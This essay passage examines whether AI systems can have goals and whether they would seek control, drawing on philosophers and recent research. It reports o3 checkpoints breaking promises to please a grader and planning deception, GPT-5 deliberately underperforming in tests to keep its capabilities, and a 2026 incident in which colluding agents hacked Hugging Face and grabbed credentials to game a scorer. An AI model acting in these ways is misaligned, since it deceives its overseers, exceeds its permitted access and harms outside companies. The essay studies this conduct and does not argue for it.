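Andreessen gives no reason why only living things can have goals. A heat-seeking missile isn't alive, but it turns to follow an aircraft. If goals have to be felt, he could reply that the missile has none, but it would still endanger the pilot. The writer Alan Jacobs, in notes on Andreessen's essay, points out that it also promises every child an "infinitely compassionate" AI tutor. If Andreessen means only that the tutor will behave compassionately, he has to allow that another program could behave ruthlessly.

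Unlike these three, O'Reilly's *AI's desire* relies openly on what its author can imagine. The author can picture a program that notices it is failing too often and goes back to training, and a robot that groans when somebody damages it, but "can't imagine" the robot feeling pain as a person or an animal would. The author adds that this has nothing to do with the capabilities of the hardware or software. On the evidential thesis, this failure to imagine pain may be some evidence against felt desire in machines, but it is hardly any evidence about what machines will do, because the author could easily imagine the behaviour.

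### Häggström's z-desires

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Searle's Chinese room argument fails. But in *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?* he grants the whole argument for the sake of discussion and argues that it still wouldn't rule out dangerous machines.

Häggström starts from Searle's admission that a program might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Suppose engineers build such a program to duplicate a particular woman's behaviour. If Searle is right, the program has no consciousness, beliefs or desires. But it must contain structures that affect its behaviour as her beliefs and desires affect hers, or it wouldn't behave as she does. Häggström calls these structures z-beliefs and z-desires. The "z" stands for "zombie", the philosophers' term for a being that behaves like a conscious person but feels nothing.

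The woman can form new desires, such as a desire that Manchester United win the league or a desire to wipe out humanity. Her duplicate must then be able to form the corresponding z-desires, including the z-desire to wipe out humanity. Searle has to accept this or take back his admission.

Häggström offers a chess example for readers who find brain duplicates far-fetched. A chess program scores the positions it might reach, and it can tune its scoring by playing many fast games against itself. It may come to give high scores to positions that combine a certain arrangement of pawns with both rooks on the c-file, one of the board's eight columns. It will then tend to move both rooks there, although no programmer told it to. Searle would say that the program doesn't really want its rooks on the c-file and isn't really playing chess, but the opponent still has to deal with the rooks there.

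Häggström then applies this to Bostrom's best-known example. Somebody builds a machine to make as many paperclips as it can. Once it is superintelligent, it works out that people will try to stop it turning the galaxy into paperclips, so it forms the instrumental goal of wiping them out. Searle would have to call this a mere z-desire. Häggström replies that chess programs already form z-desires that nobody gave them, and asks why a far more capable machine couldn't form this one. If it did, people would be in danger whether or not the desire was real.

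His reply also answers Levine's remark that a computer would have no objection if people changed its instructions to keep themselves in charge. That is true if objecting means resenting the change. But a computer could act to prevent the change without resenting it, just as a chess program moves its queen out of danger without resenting the queen's loss.

Searle also distinguished things that exist whatever anyone thinks, such as mountains, from things that depend on people's attitudes, such as money. In a later letter to The New York Review of Books, he wrote that the information in computers, like the information in books, depends on conscious minds. On this view, the paperclip machine would have a goal only in the sense that people describe it as having one. But the paperclips it made and the deaths it caused would be real whatever anyone thought.

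His example of the heart also counts against his argument. An artificial heart is a real pump because it moves blood. To be dangerous, a machine has to select actions that bring about some outcome in the world. A chess program really selects winning moves, so in this respect it is like an artificial heart rather than a computer model of a heart.

Searle also wrote that if an artificial brain doesn't have the right inner processes, "the behavior that results is irrelevant". Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, thinks this is backwards, because the danger of AI comes from what it does. Searle's remark is reasonable for the project he was discussing, which was to build something with a mind, but whether a machine will kill people is a different question.

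### Russell on decisions without malice

Häggström rejects premise 2, that the malice must be real. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in a reply to Brooks and others that MIRI quotes, rejects premise 1, that there has to be any malice. He worries mainly about machines that are very good at making decisions that score well on the measure of success somebody gave them. That measure may leave out things people care about. He also expects any sufficiently capable system to protect its own existence and gather resources because both would help with its task, which is the thesis of instrumental convergence.

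Russell explains the trouble with incomplete measures mathematically. Suppose a system controls *n* variables, and its measure of success depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is less than *n*. The system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. For example, a program runs the pumps on a farm beside a river that holds 100 units of water. Each unit it pumps adds one unit to the harvest, so

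harvest = *w*, and water left in the river = 100 − *w*.

The program's measure of success includes the harvest but not the water left in the river. The best plan by that measure is *w* = 100, which leaves the river dry. The program chooses this plan without any hostility toward fish. The result depends heavily on whether the designer gets the measure right. If each unit of river water had counted for twice as much as a unit of harvest, the best plan would have been to pump nothing.

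Software has done damage without any desire to. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of unintended trades in 45 minutes and lost 440 million dollars. Bostrom had already set aside the question of real motives in a footnote to the book Searle was reviewing. He thought a superintelligent machine could have "true intentionality", but that this was irrelevant to the book's concerns.

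Russell's reply refutes the claim that harm needs malice, but it doesn't show that the harm would be very large. A farmer who sees the river falling can switch off the pumps. The paperclip machine is frightening because it anticipates being switched off and acts first to prevent it, so the example assumes a system that has a very broad understanding of the world and keeps pursuing its goal when people interfere.

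### How far functional desires reach

Häggström's brain duplicate could have any desire a person could have, but nobody has built one. Chess programs, his other example, do exist, but their z-desires never extend beyond the board. A losing program won't try to bribe the referee, because its model of the world doesn't include one. Boden and Brooks could therefore accept everything Häggström says about chess programs and still doubt that anyone will build a machine with functional desires as wide-ranging as a person's.

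The rooks are also a poor match for the paperclip machine's plan. The program's preference for the c-file is a habit acquired in training, while the paperclip machine reasons that people are in its way. A better chess example is a program that looks several moves ahead, finds that an enemy knight is guarding against checkmate, and captures the knight. It does so because the knight is an obstacle, without bearing it any ill will. This is closer to what the paperclip machine does, although the chess program's plan is limited to the board.

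When Häggström asks "why in the world" a superintelligent machine couldn't form the z-desire to wipe out humanity, he is also reporting a failure to conceive, because not being able to think of an obstacle doesn't show that there isn't one. But Searle said that the lack of consciousness was an obstacle, and Häggström does show that it isn't.

Whether a machine's goals last is a separate problem. A person can want something for decades and adjust their plans as circumstances change, but a language model may express one preference in one conversation and the opposite in the next. An aim that lasts only as long as a conversation could hardly produce a takeover, though it can still do harm, as Knight Capital's trading software did in 45 minutes. Engineers can also make a goal last by storing it outside the model and supplying it at every step. Häggström's argument doesn't establish how well this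 works, and Searle's doesn't rule it out.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has defined AI wants so as to avoid the dispute over feeling. Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, explains that for Gowers a want is outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of "as fulfilling aims", whether or not the system has any felt urges. Gowers splits the risk of extinction into three factors:

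P(doom) = P(W) × P(K given W) × P(A given K and W).

The three events are that AI systems want anything at all (W), that they want us dead (K), and that they can cause our deaths (A). Gowers puts P(W) at "basically 100%" on this definition.

A sceptic who thinks wants must be felt would put P(W) much lower, but would then have to add the risk from machines that feel nothing. Gowers's definition leaves out none of the risk, but it makes wanting so common that P(W) is not very informative. If even chess programs have wants, then knowing that a system wants something gives us little reason to expect it to want us dead. Changing the definition changes which factor people disagree about, but it doesn't change the overall risk.

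### What the intentional stance settles

Gowers's definition resembles an older idea of Dennett's. Taking the intentional stance towards something means predicting its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. You work out what it should believe and want in its position, and expect it to act to get what it wants. You could instead predict its behaviour from the laws of physics, or from what it was designed to do. Hardly anyone could predict a chess program's next move from the currents in its chips, but any decent player can predict that it will save its queen. Dennett held that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is, by definition, an intentional system. To avoid attributing beliefs to thermometers, he required that the intentional stance explain a thing better than treating it as an ordinary physical object or artefact would.

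If treating a machine as having aims is the best way to predict it, then someone who refuses to do so because its aims aren't real will predict it less well. But successful predictions don't show that the machine feels anything, or what it will do in circumstances very different from those in which people tested the predictions. For example, we can predict a chess program's moves very well by assuming that it wants to win, but that assumption doesn't help us predict what it would do with a bank account.

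Many people also dislike the suggestion that whether something is an agent depends on how useful it is for others to describe it as one. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) keeps Dennett's method but treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. List also proposes that a mental state makes the difference to an action if the agent would not have acted that way without the state, and would still have acted that way with it in other similar circumstances.

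We can test whether a goal explains a machine's behavior by changing the goal or the machine's environment. Suppose an AI agent has the goal of booking the cheapest flight. If somebody changes the stored goal to the fastest flight, the agent should book that one instead. If the goal stays the same but the airline redesigns its website, the agent should still find the cheapest flight. If it reliably does both, the goal explains the booking better than any list of the numbers inside the network. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) takes a similar approach and treats agency as a matter of degree, depending on how well a system adapts its actions as if it had beliefs and goals.

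One objection is that a language model only produces likely text, so it doesn't need beliefs or goals. In reply, List cites an argument by the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that representing the world accurately helps a system predict text about it, so training might well produce something like beliefs. The researchers Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found parts of language models that reliably encode where places are and when events happened. This is evidence for something like beliefs, but much weaker evidence for anything like desires, because a system can represent where Toronto is without being disposed to go there.

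### Theories of desire applied to language agents

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, make a more direct case for machine desire. They discuss language agents, which are language models inside a larger program that lets them observe, remember and plan. Their main example is a simulated town called Smallville. Each resident had a backstory in plain English and a running record of what it had seen. The language model picked out important memories, drew general conclusions from them and wrote a daily plan, which the agent could revise as things happened. One resident's backstory gave it the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It went around the whole town inviting people, asked them what they would like to do, and used their answers in its planning.

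Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then ask whether such an agent has desires according to the main philosophical theories.

| Theory | What having a desire requires | Does the party planner have desires? |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositional | Being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy the desire if one's beliefs were true | Yes |
| Interpretationist | Behaving in ways that make sense in the light of the desire | Yes |
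| Representational | An inner representation that has meaning and causes suitable behaviour | Yes |
| Common-sense functionalist | A state that plays the role everyday psychology gives to desire | Yes |
| Functionalist, based on human psychology | A state that plays the role scientists find desire playing in human minds | Perhaps not |
| Hedonic | Being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems that one has got the thing | Not unless it can be conscious |

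This is a strong case against anyone who thinks it obvious that programs can't want anything, but counting theories doesn't show which is true. Searle would also dispute the verdict on the representational theory. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that the sentences in the agent's memory plainly have meaning, because they are in English. Searle would say that, like a shopping list, they have meaning only to people who read English, not to the agent. And since the programmers gave the party planner its goal, the example shows an agent working out for itself how to pursue a goal, but not acquiring a new final goal.

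*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that there is no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality or agency people attribute to them. On one theory it discusses, a model's words are about the world because the model produces them using a link between its inner states and the world. The article argues that even if this is right, it doesn't follow that the model uses the link intentionally. This is a fair criticism of inferring a mind from meaningful words, but it does less to weaken the party planner argument, which relies on what the agent does over a whole day.

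Theories on which the party planner has no desires matter less for safety than they seem to. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe the philosopher Chris Heathwood's distinction between being disposed to get something and being genuinely attracted to it. Heathwood thinks that only genuine attraction affects how well someone's life goes, so the distinction matters for whether a machine could be happy. But a machine disposed to take over would be dangerous even if it were not at all attracted to the idea.

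### Whether sustained agency needs feeling

A sceptic can answer all this by denying that the behaviour is possible without feelings. On this view, z-desires could be enough for a chess game or a party, but nothing without feelings could pursue an open-ended aim for years. This is a better defence than Searle's, because if it is right, machines without feelings won't do the dangerous things. It also contradicts Searle, who admitted that an unconscious program might duplicate everything a person does.

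A Gizmodo article defended a version of the view, citing the neuroscientists Jaak Panksepp and Kent Berridge on seeking and wanting. It argued that animals feel their drives, that everything from chasing dinner to playing chess builds on those drives, and that information processing has no purpose or direction without them. By this account, robots that look for a charger when their batteries run low have nothing like the pain of hunger.

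Evolution suggests why feelings might do something that a stored instruction can't. Hunger, pain and fear are hard to ignore, and animals that could easily ignore them tended to die without offspring. Animals alive today therefore have bodies that pull their attention back to whatever matters most, even in situations none of their ancestors met. A language model told to look after its own servers has no such history, so it might do the job well until something trivial distracted it. Some support also comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who described patients with damage to the front of the brain. They reasoned well in tests, but they had lost much of their emotional response and made ruinous decisions in everyday life.

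This argument is an induction from every creature known to pursue open-ended aims, together with an explanation of what feelings contribute, so it doesn't rely on inconceivability. Its main weakness is that these creatures share ancestors, and so also share cells, blood and a need for food. Observing them can't show which shared traits an agent must have. Companies are a possible exception, since a company can pursue a market for decades without feeling anything, but a defender can fairly reply that companies consist of people who have feelings.

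Berridge's research also fits the argument less well than it seems to. He found that wanting and liking can occur separately in the brain, and he has argued that wanting can influence behaviour without the person feeling it. If so, an animal doesn't necessarily feel the process that keeps it pursuing something.

The blog Conscious Entities raises a more general difficulty in its review of Boden's lecture. If feelings help to cause what people do, they belong to the natural world, and machines could in principle have them. If they cause nothing, it is hard to see how they could keep anyone going. A defender can accept that feelings are natural causes and say that only living bodies can produce them, just as only certain materials conduct electricity. But they would also have to show that nothing else could do the same job. An engineer who wants an agent to keep its priorities in order doesn't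 have to give it hunger if a program that regularly checks its progress and reorders its tasks works just as well.

People can test whether such a program works as well. If agency depends on feeling, artificial agents should keep losing track of long tasks, no matter how good they become at short ones.

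## What AI systems have done that looks like pursuing goals

If even one program has pursued a goal, then programs can pursue goals, however hard some people find that to conceive. According to Cheung, Gowers thinks a hacking incident in July 2026 and similar cases have already put it "beyond all reasonable doubt" that AI systems can have the sort of wants that people feared.

A sceptic who disagrees has to deny that the incident is an instance of a program pursuing goals. They can't do so on the ground that a program with goals is inconceivable, because the incident was supposed to test that claim. Similarly, someone who thinks nobody can live at the antipodes can't reasonably use that belief to insist that a sailor born there must come from somewhere else. The sceptic needs another explanation for the incident. The usual ones are that somebody prompted the behaviour, that the model was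 playing a role or copying fiction, or that it was only optimising for whatever its training had rewarded.

It also matters which of these claims the sceptic is making:

- programs cannot have goals at all;
- programs have only the goals that people give them;
- programs do not seek control.

A program that pursues a goal somebody typed in is a counterexample to the claim that programs cannot have goals, but not to the other two claims. The evidence so far concerns functional desires, so it does not show whether a program feels anything.

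Some supposed examples of AI systems pursuing goals are weak evidence. In 2024 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told an American talk show that GPT-4 had failed to solve a CAPTCHA, one of the visual puzzles that websites use to keep out robots. Harari said GPT-4 then went to a website where people sell their labour and asked a worker to solve the puzzle. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, he said, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. Harari repeated the story on another show and in The New York Times. Gefter disputes it in Quanta Magazine and refers readers to the transcripts of the Alignment Research Center, which ran the experiment. Harari's version doesn't mention the researchers after the test begins. The more of the goal and the plan that people supplied, the less this story, or any like it, shows about an AI system's own goals.

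### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model trained this way might learn to do what its developers want or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the model behaves the same either way, so nobody can tell from its behaviour which it learned.

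Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, told them apart by changing what models believed. They took saved versions of o3, an OpenAI model, from early and late in a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences.

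Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could complete their coding task only by breaking the promise. The measure of how far a model sides with the grader is

gap = P(breaks promise, if it believes the grader rewards finishing) − P(breaks promise, if it believes the grader rewards honesty).

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
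|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 per cent | 24 per cent | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87 per cent | 9 per cent | 78 points |

A model that did what OpenAI's leaders wanted would have broken the promise more often when they wanted the task finished, which would have given it a negative gap. The late version did the opposite. In one transcript, which Højmark and colleagues chose as a striking example, it recalled that the leaders treat any broken commitment as a serious failure, then planned what it called "explicit deception". The early and late versions differed in the same way on another test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators.

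Højmark and colleagues also tried preferences with no moral importance, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. The grader's influence, averaged over 14 tests, grew during training. The results changed much less when they tested conflicts between users and OpenAI's leaders, or between either group and an invented European law. So training had not simply made the model more responsive to whatever it had read.

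This experiment is fairly good evidence against two of the rival explanations. The prompt contained nothing about what the grader rewarded, so the model was not following an instruction to satisfy it. The invented documents described what people and graders reward, not how an AI behaves, so the model couldn't have copied the behaviour from them. Science fiction can't explain the difference between 87 and 9 per cent either, because both copies had learned from the same fiction.

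The evidence has other weaknesses. It comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on invented documents may also have had side effects. Both copies of the early version broke the promise much less often than the early version had before this training, perhaps because the documents discussed honesty so much. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. The method usually identified whom each model had been trained to please, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users scored as leaning slightly towards the grader. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that taught them to cheat on coding tasks. In one, the average shift towards the grader was 86 points, compared with 33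 in the same model without that training. In the other, it was 15 points, compared with 2.

The results bear mainly on the claim that programs have only the goals people give them. OpenAI did not want a model that breaks promises to please a grader. A sceptic can answer that OpenAI built the grader and ran the training, so it did give the model this goal. But "giving" a program a goal can mean causing it to have the goal or intending it to. A school that rewards high marks may cause pupils to study the examiner instead of the subject without intending to. If "give" means "cause", the claim is true of any trained program, but it isn't reassuring because training can cause goals that nobody intended. The late version of o3 looks like a counterexample if "give" means "intend".

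The experiment reveals much less about control. A model might want the grader's approval as a final goal, or only as an instrumental goal, for example because approval protects it from modification. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, and their numbers are consistent with either. The difference would matter if graders lost their power over the model, because a model that wanted approval only for protection would then have no reason to keep pleasing them.

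### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden code. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way.

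Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave one another messages and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attackers got into many of its servers and obtained some private data.

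OpenAI (2026) first explained that the models were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test, but the investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool an automatic scorer. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden code for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the code in the intended way. They spent the following days looking for information about it. The scorer that OpenAI used made no such check, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

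Their mistake is good evidence that they had goals, at least in the functional sense. They had no actual reason to attack anyone, since they could have handed in their codes on the first day. To explain why they carried on, we have to mention what they believed and were trying to achieve, because a list of the computations inside them would not explain it nearly as well.

Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or the records of other agents' attempts. Sixty-six were interested in gaining access or credentials more generally, and 21 in helping other agents. Most had several motives. An AI model sorted the motives, and the investigators didn't have time to check the sorting carefully.

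The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue anyway because "task impossible, peers doing it". Others refused, including one that called the intrusion "clearly unethical". Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none tried to. Ethical objections sometimes changed what the agents did. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea because it amounted to manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped it.

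Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own results, in order to provide information to agents still at work. One agent that still had a very large computing budget hesitated, then agreed to sacrifice itself after the others urged it to. It reasoned that it had little to lose, because it had already seen its hidden code and expected the scorer to fail it.

The agents tried to solve the tasks because OpenAI instructed them to, but OpenAI didn't instruct them to help one another and had meant to keep them apart. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised cooperation began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams. If so, the agents' willingness to help one another is another goal that training caused and nobody intended, at least in these circumstances.

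Wijk and colleagues admit several weaknesses in their evidence. They could not run the internal OpenAI model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved. They had roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and relied heavily on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read them. Sol accounted for the other 5 per cent of the agents, so it was helping to analyse its own behaviour. The investigators worry that it made the agents seem better coordinated, or better intentioned, than they were. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of how training had produced the behaviour. These weaknesses cast little doubt on whether the attack took place, but they make the fine detail about motives less certain.

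Other incidents came to light that summer. According to *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), Anthropic disclosed that its agents had hacked four other companies, and Meta disclosed that its agents had hacked one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of test environments or faking results. The Hugging Face attack therefore wasn't unique, but nobody has compared these counts with the number of tasks that agents completed without incident, so they don't show how common such behaviour is.

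### Prompts, roles and stories

Prompting explains part of what happened. OpenAI had told the agents to hack something and had switched off safeguards it applies to its public products. It later tested how readily a model attacks the surrounding systems during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. A sceptic can fairly say the agents' behaviour depended heavily on how people had set them up.

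But the instructions also told the agents to use only the specified flaw, so the attack went against the prompt. A hundredfold reduction also doesn't necessarily make the behaviour rare. If 5 per cent of 20,000 agents would attack other systems, a hundredfold reduction would cut the number from 1,000 to 10. In July, a single agent's discovery was enough to bring in hundreds of others. Even if prompting fully explained the behaviour, people would still write careless prompts, and some would write malicious ones.

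Another possibility is that the agents were playing a part. When they discovered one another, they wrote things like "OH MY GOD!", and some called themselves a swarm, language more typical of film scripts than of engineering logs. Models also often suspect that they are in a test and may perform for it. Researchers at OpenAI describe models whose reasoning about how they would be graded became so elaborate that it was unclear whether they thought they were in a test of alignment. Good behaviour can be a performance too. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a model decided to do what users wanted because it thought that graders would reward this.

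A model playing a role might stop abruptly when the context changes, as an actor playing a burglar stops when the scene ends. That is a real reason to doubt that such behaviour would last long enough for a takeover. But a model with access to real systems can still do harm while it plays the role. And if it plays the same role in every task and acts on its beliefs accordingly, the role predicts its behaviour just as well as a goal would.

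Ball argues that the AI industry has drawn on a long cultural history of tales about intelligent machines to spread the idea of extinction. This could be true even if every reported detail of the Hugging Face incident is correct. AI companies may well benefit from seeming to build something formidable, so some caution is reasonable when OpenAI describes its own failure as a "warning shot". However, some of the evidence for the intrusion comes from Hugging Face, which detected it and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it with its own models.

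The same tales might have influenced the models, which learned to write from text that includes plenty of science fiction. An agent that joins a swarm would then be continuing a familiar plot. But in those plots, machines conspire against people and fight to stay switched on, whereas the agents of July rarely reasoned about how to hide from people. They mostly aimed to deceive a scorer, and some volunteered to end their own runs. Fiction also has self-sacrificing comrades, so this doesn't rule out imitation, but plots about marking schemes are probably rare. Even if imitation fully explained the agents' behaviour, they would still have attacked a real company.

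### Ordinary optimisation

One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". A reader replied that the system might simply have been trying very hard to complete its task, since communicating, hiding information or influencing the evaluator can all be useful ways to do that. This is the least dramatic explanation, and it fits the evidence best.

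Several of OpenAI's findings support this reader. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any of its models before the incident, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed during the attack. The agents therefore conspired mainly on tasks they had little chance of solving honestly. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had then reinforced these attempts.

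*Training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, a forum post, suggests why agents that understood the harm went ahead anyway. It distinguishes knowing what an action would lead to from letting that knowledge affect the choice. An agent may be able to explain what happens when a company discovers an intruder, but give those consequences little weight after a long struggle with an obstacle.

If this is right, the agents were not malicious and were only trying to get a good mark and, in some cases, to help one another. That removes much of what frightens people about such stories. The agents would still have had functional goals, because having one means trying very hard to complete a task and choosing actions that help, so this explanation doesn't support the claim that programs cannot have goals. It also implies more danger than the other explanations do. A developer can rewrite a bad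 prompt or train a model on fewer stories about robots, but optimisation is what makes these systems useful, and developers are deliberately making them better at it.

Kaplan accepts part of this. In his interview with Lehmann, given after the summer's incidents, he compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite, but treats agents as different. He worries about cybersecurity and about who is liable when a product does harm, but dismisses an uprising as nonsense. These views are consistent, since a powerful tool can be dangerous without rebelling. But to rule out a takeover, he needs to explain why systems that broke into another company for a test score would never find control over people useful for a bigger task.

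None of these explanations makes the agents harmless, because under each of them the agents still did what the investigators describe. Gefter, by contrast, disputes the facts of the CAPTCHA story, and if the story is wrong, there may be no danger to explain. Disputing the facts would also be the most effective reply to the Hugging Face case, but there the outside investigators read the agents' own records, and the victim had reported the intrusion independently.

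### How close any of this comes to seeking control

*Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a more direct conflict between a model and the people in charge of it. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, Apollo found that the model sometimes did badly in tests on purpose to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. It deceived people less often than o3. Apollo also found that the goals in a model's instructions had a significant influence, especially strong statements such as "Your only goal is X".

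A sceptic can reasonably reply that the model was told to care about only one thing and did as it was told, so programs still have only the final goals people give them. But the model also pursued an instrumental goal, keeping its capabilities, by misleading the people who might have removed them. This is a small example of a system resisting human control without any wish to dominate.

The Hugging Face agents went further in acquiring resources. OpenAI says some of them stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access, information and credentials because these might be useful to the group. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. But there is no sign that they sought lasting control over anybody. When Hugging Face shut them out, some of those still running waited, and one told the others that a stolen credential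 no longer worked.

These agents' project did not depend on any one of them surviving, which weakens a possible objection that they were too short-lived to threaten anyone. Each ran for a few days at most before its budget ran out or somebody stopped it. But the agent that started the message board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which then directed work by hundreds of others. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board at the beginning of July, before these agents started. They had never seen it, and they built a new one within about a day.

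## The claim that an AI would have no reason to dominate

None of the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 seems to have wanted lasting control over anybody. Some sceptics would have expected this, because they think a machine has no reason to want control. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador gave the best-known version of their argument in 2019, in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. It has four steps:

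1. The drive to dominate evolved in some social animals, including our ancestors, because it helped them survive and reproduce.
2. Intelligence doesn't produce this drive. It is only a means of reaching goals, whatever they are.
3. AI systems did not come about through natural selection, so they did not acquire a survival instinct or a drive to dominate.
4. So an AI will not want to dominate people unless somebody builds the drive in.

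Zador and LeCun support the second step with examples of other clever animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. Female orangutans live mostly alone and don't seek dominance. Males of both species do fight, but over access to females. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance has more to do with testosterone than intelligence, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

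This is good evidence that a creature can be intelligent without wanting to dominate, but most people who fear a takeover already accept that. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an agent with any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. LeCun and Zador think this lets an AI serve whatever goals people set for it, while Bostrom thinks it means an extremely intelligent AI could have no concern for people. Both could be right, so they disagree mainly about how reliably people can give an AI the goals they intend.

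### Pinker, LeCun and Cashmore

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar argument in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He thinks that people who expect AI to seize power are projecting the psychology of an aggressive male onto intelligence in general. He offers women as a counterexample, since they are highly intelligent but don't have the same desire for conquest.

Pinker also doubts that a machine could take over by accident, by following an instruction too literally. He finds it absurd that a machine could be clever enough to outwit humanity and too stupid to understand what people had asked for. This doesn't fit very well with his other argument, that intelligence doesn't supply goals. If that is right, an AI could understand exactly what people want and still not care, as a confidence trickster understands what the victim wants. Pinker could answer that engineers will build the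 AI to care, but then he is relying on the engineers and not on the AI's intelligence.

The Decoder's *'Apex species'* describes a 2023 post in which LeCun returned to the subject. He wrote that the smartest person in a company is not automatically the boss, and that the urge to dominate has "absolutely nothing to do with intelligence". He expected AI to surpass people in every domain but people to stay in charge, because they have the urge to dominate and AI would not. "We will design AI to be like the supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member," he wrote. LeCun has also proposed systems that could only pursue objectives people give them, within fixed guardrails. In Seoul in October 2026 he relied more on the slow pace of progress, which concerns AI's capabilities rather than its motives.

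The third step is weaker if Cashmore is right about unfeeling programs that modify their own code and compete for resources. An oak tree doesn't want anything, yet selection has given it thick bark that helps it survive. Similarly, programs that happened to keep their share of computing power would leave more copies, so eventually most surviving programs would be good at keeping it. Developers don't train today's models in quite this way, but other kinds of selection might produce similar tendencies, so Zador and LeCun need more than the fact that AI didn't evolve in the wild to support their argument.

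### Whether "I see no reason" means there is none

By the sorting test, this is an argument from the absence of a motive. Zador and LeCun argue that machines lack the usual cause of the drive to dominate.

This reason is weaker if the drive has other causes, or if something besides the drive could lead an AI to seek control. A doctor can rule out malaria in a patient who has never been near an infected mosquito, because people hardly ever catch it any other way. But the doctor can't rule out a cough just because the patient has never smoked, since coughs have many other causes.

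The article asks, "Why would a sentient AI want to take over the world?" and answers, "It wouldn't." This is fair as shorthand for the argument about evolution. On its own, it would be an argument from inconceivability, because it would infer that there is no reason from not seeing one.

Someone who finds no motive can conclude that there is none only after a thorough search. In 2019, a search would have quickly turned up a candidate motive. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had published it in 2008, and Bostrom had developed it in a paper and a well-known book. Zador and LeCun discuss HAL and Skynet but not this motive, which requires no drive to dominate.

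### Control as a means to something else

An AI could want control as an instrumental goal even if, as Zador and LeCun argue, it would not have dominance as a final goal. Being in charge is a final goal for somebody who loves giving orders. A film crew that closes a street for the morning takes control of it from the residents, but the crew only wants a shot without cars in it, and nobody on the crew needs to enjoy ordering residents about.

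People have cleared large areas of orangutans' forest to grow palm oil, not out of a drive to dominate orangutans.

Russell's reply to Brooks relied on the thesis of instrumental convergence, which Omohundro and Bostrom developed. They argued that agents with very different final goals would find the same instrumental goals useful, including surviving, acquiring resources, keeping their present goals and improving their abilities. Russell's illustration is that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee therefore has a reason to stay in operation, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct.

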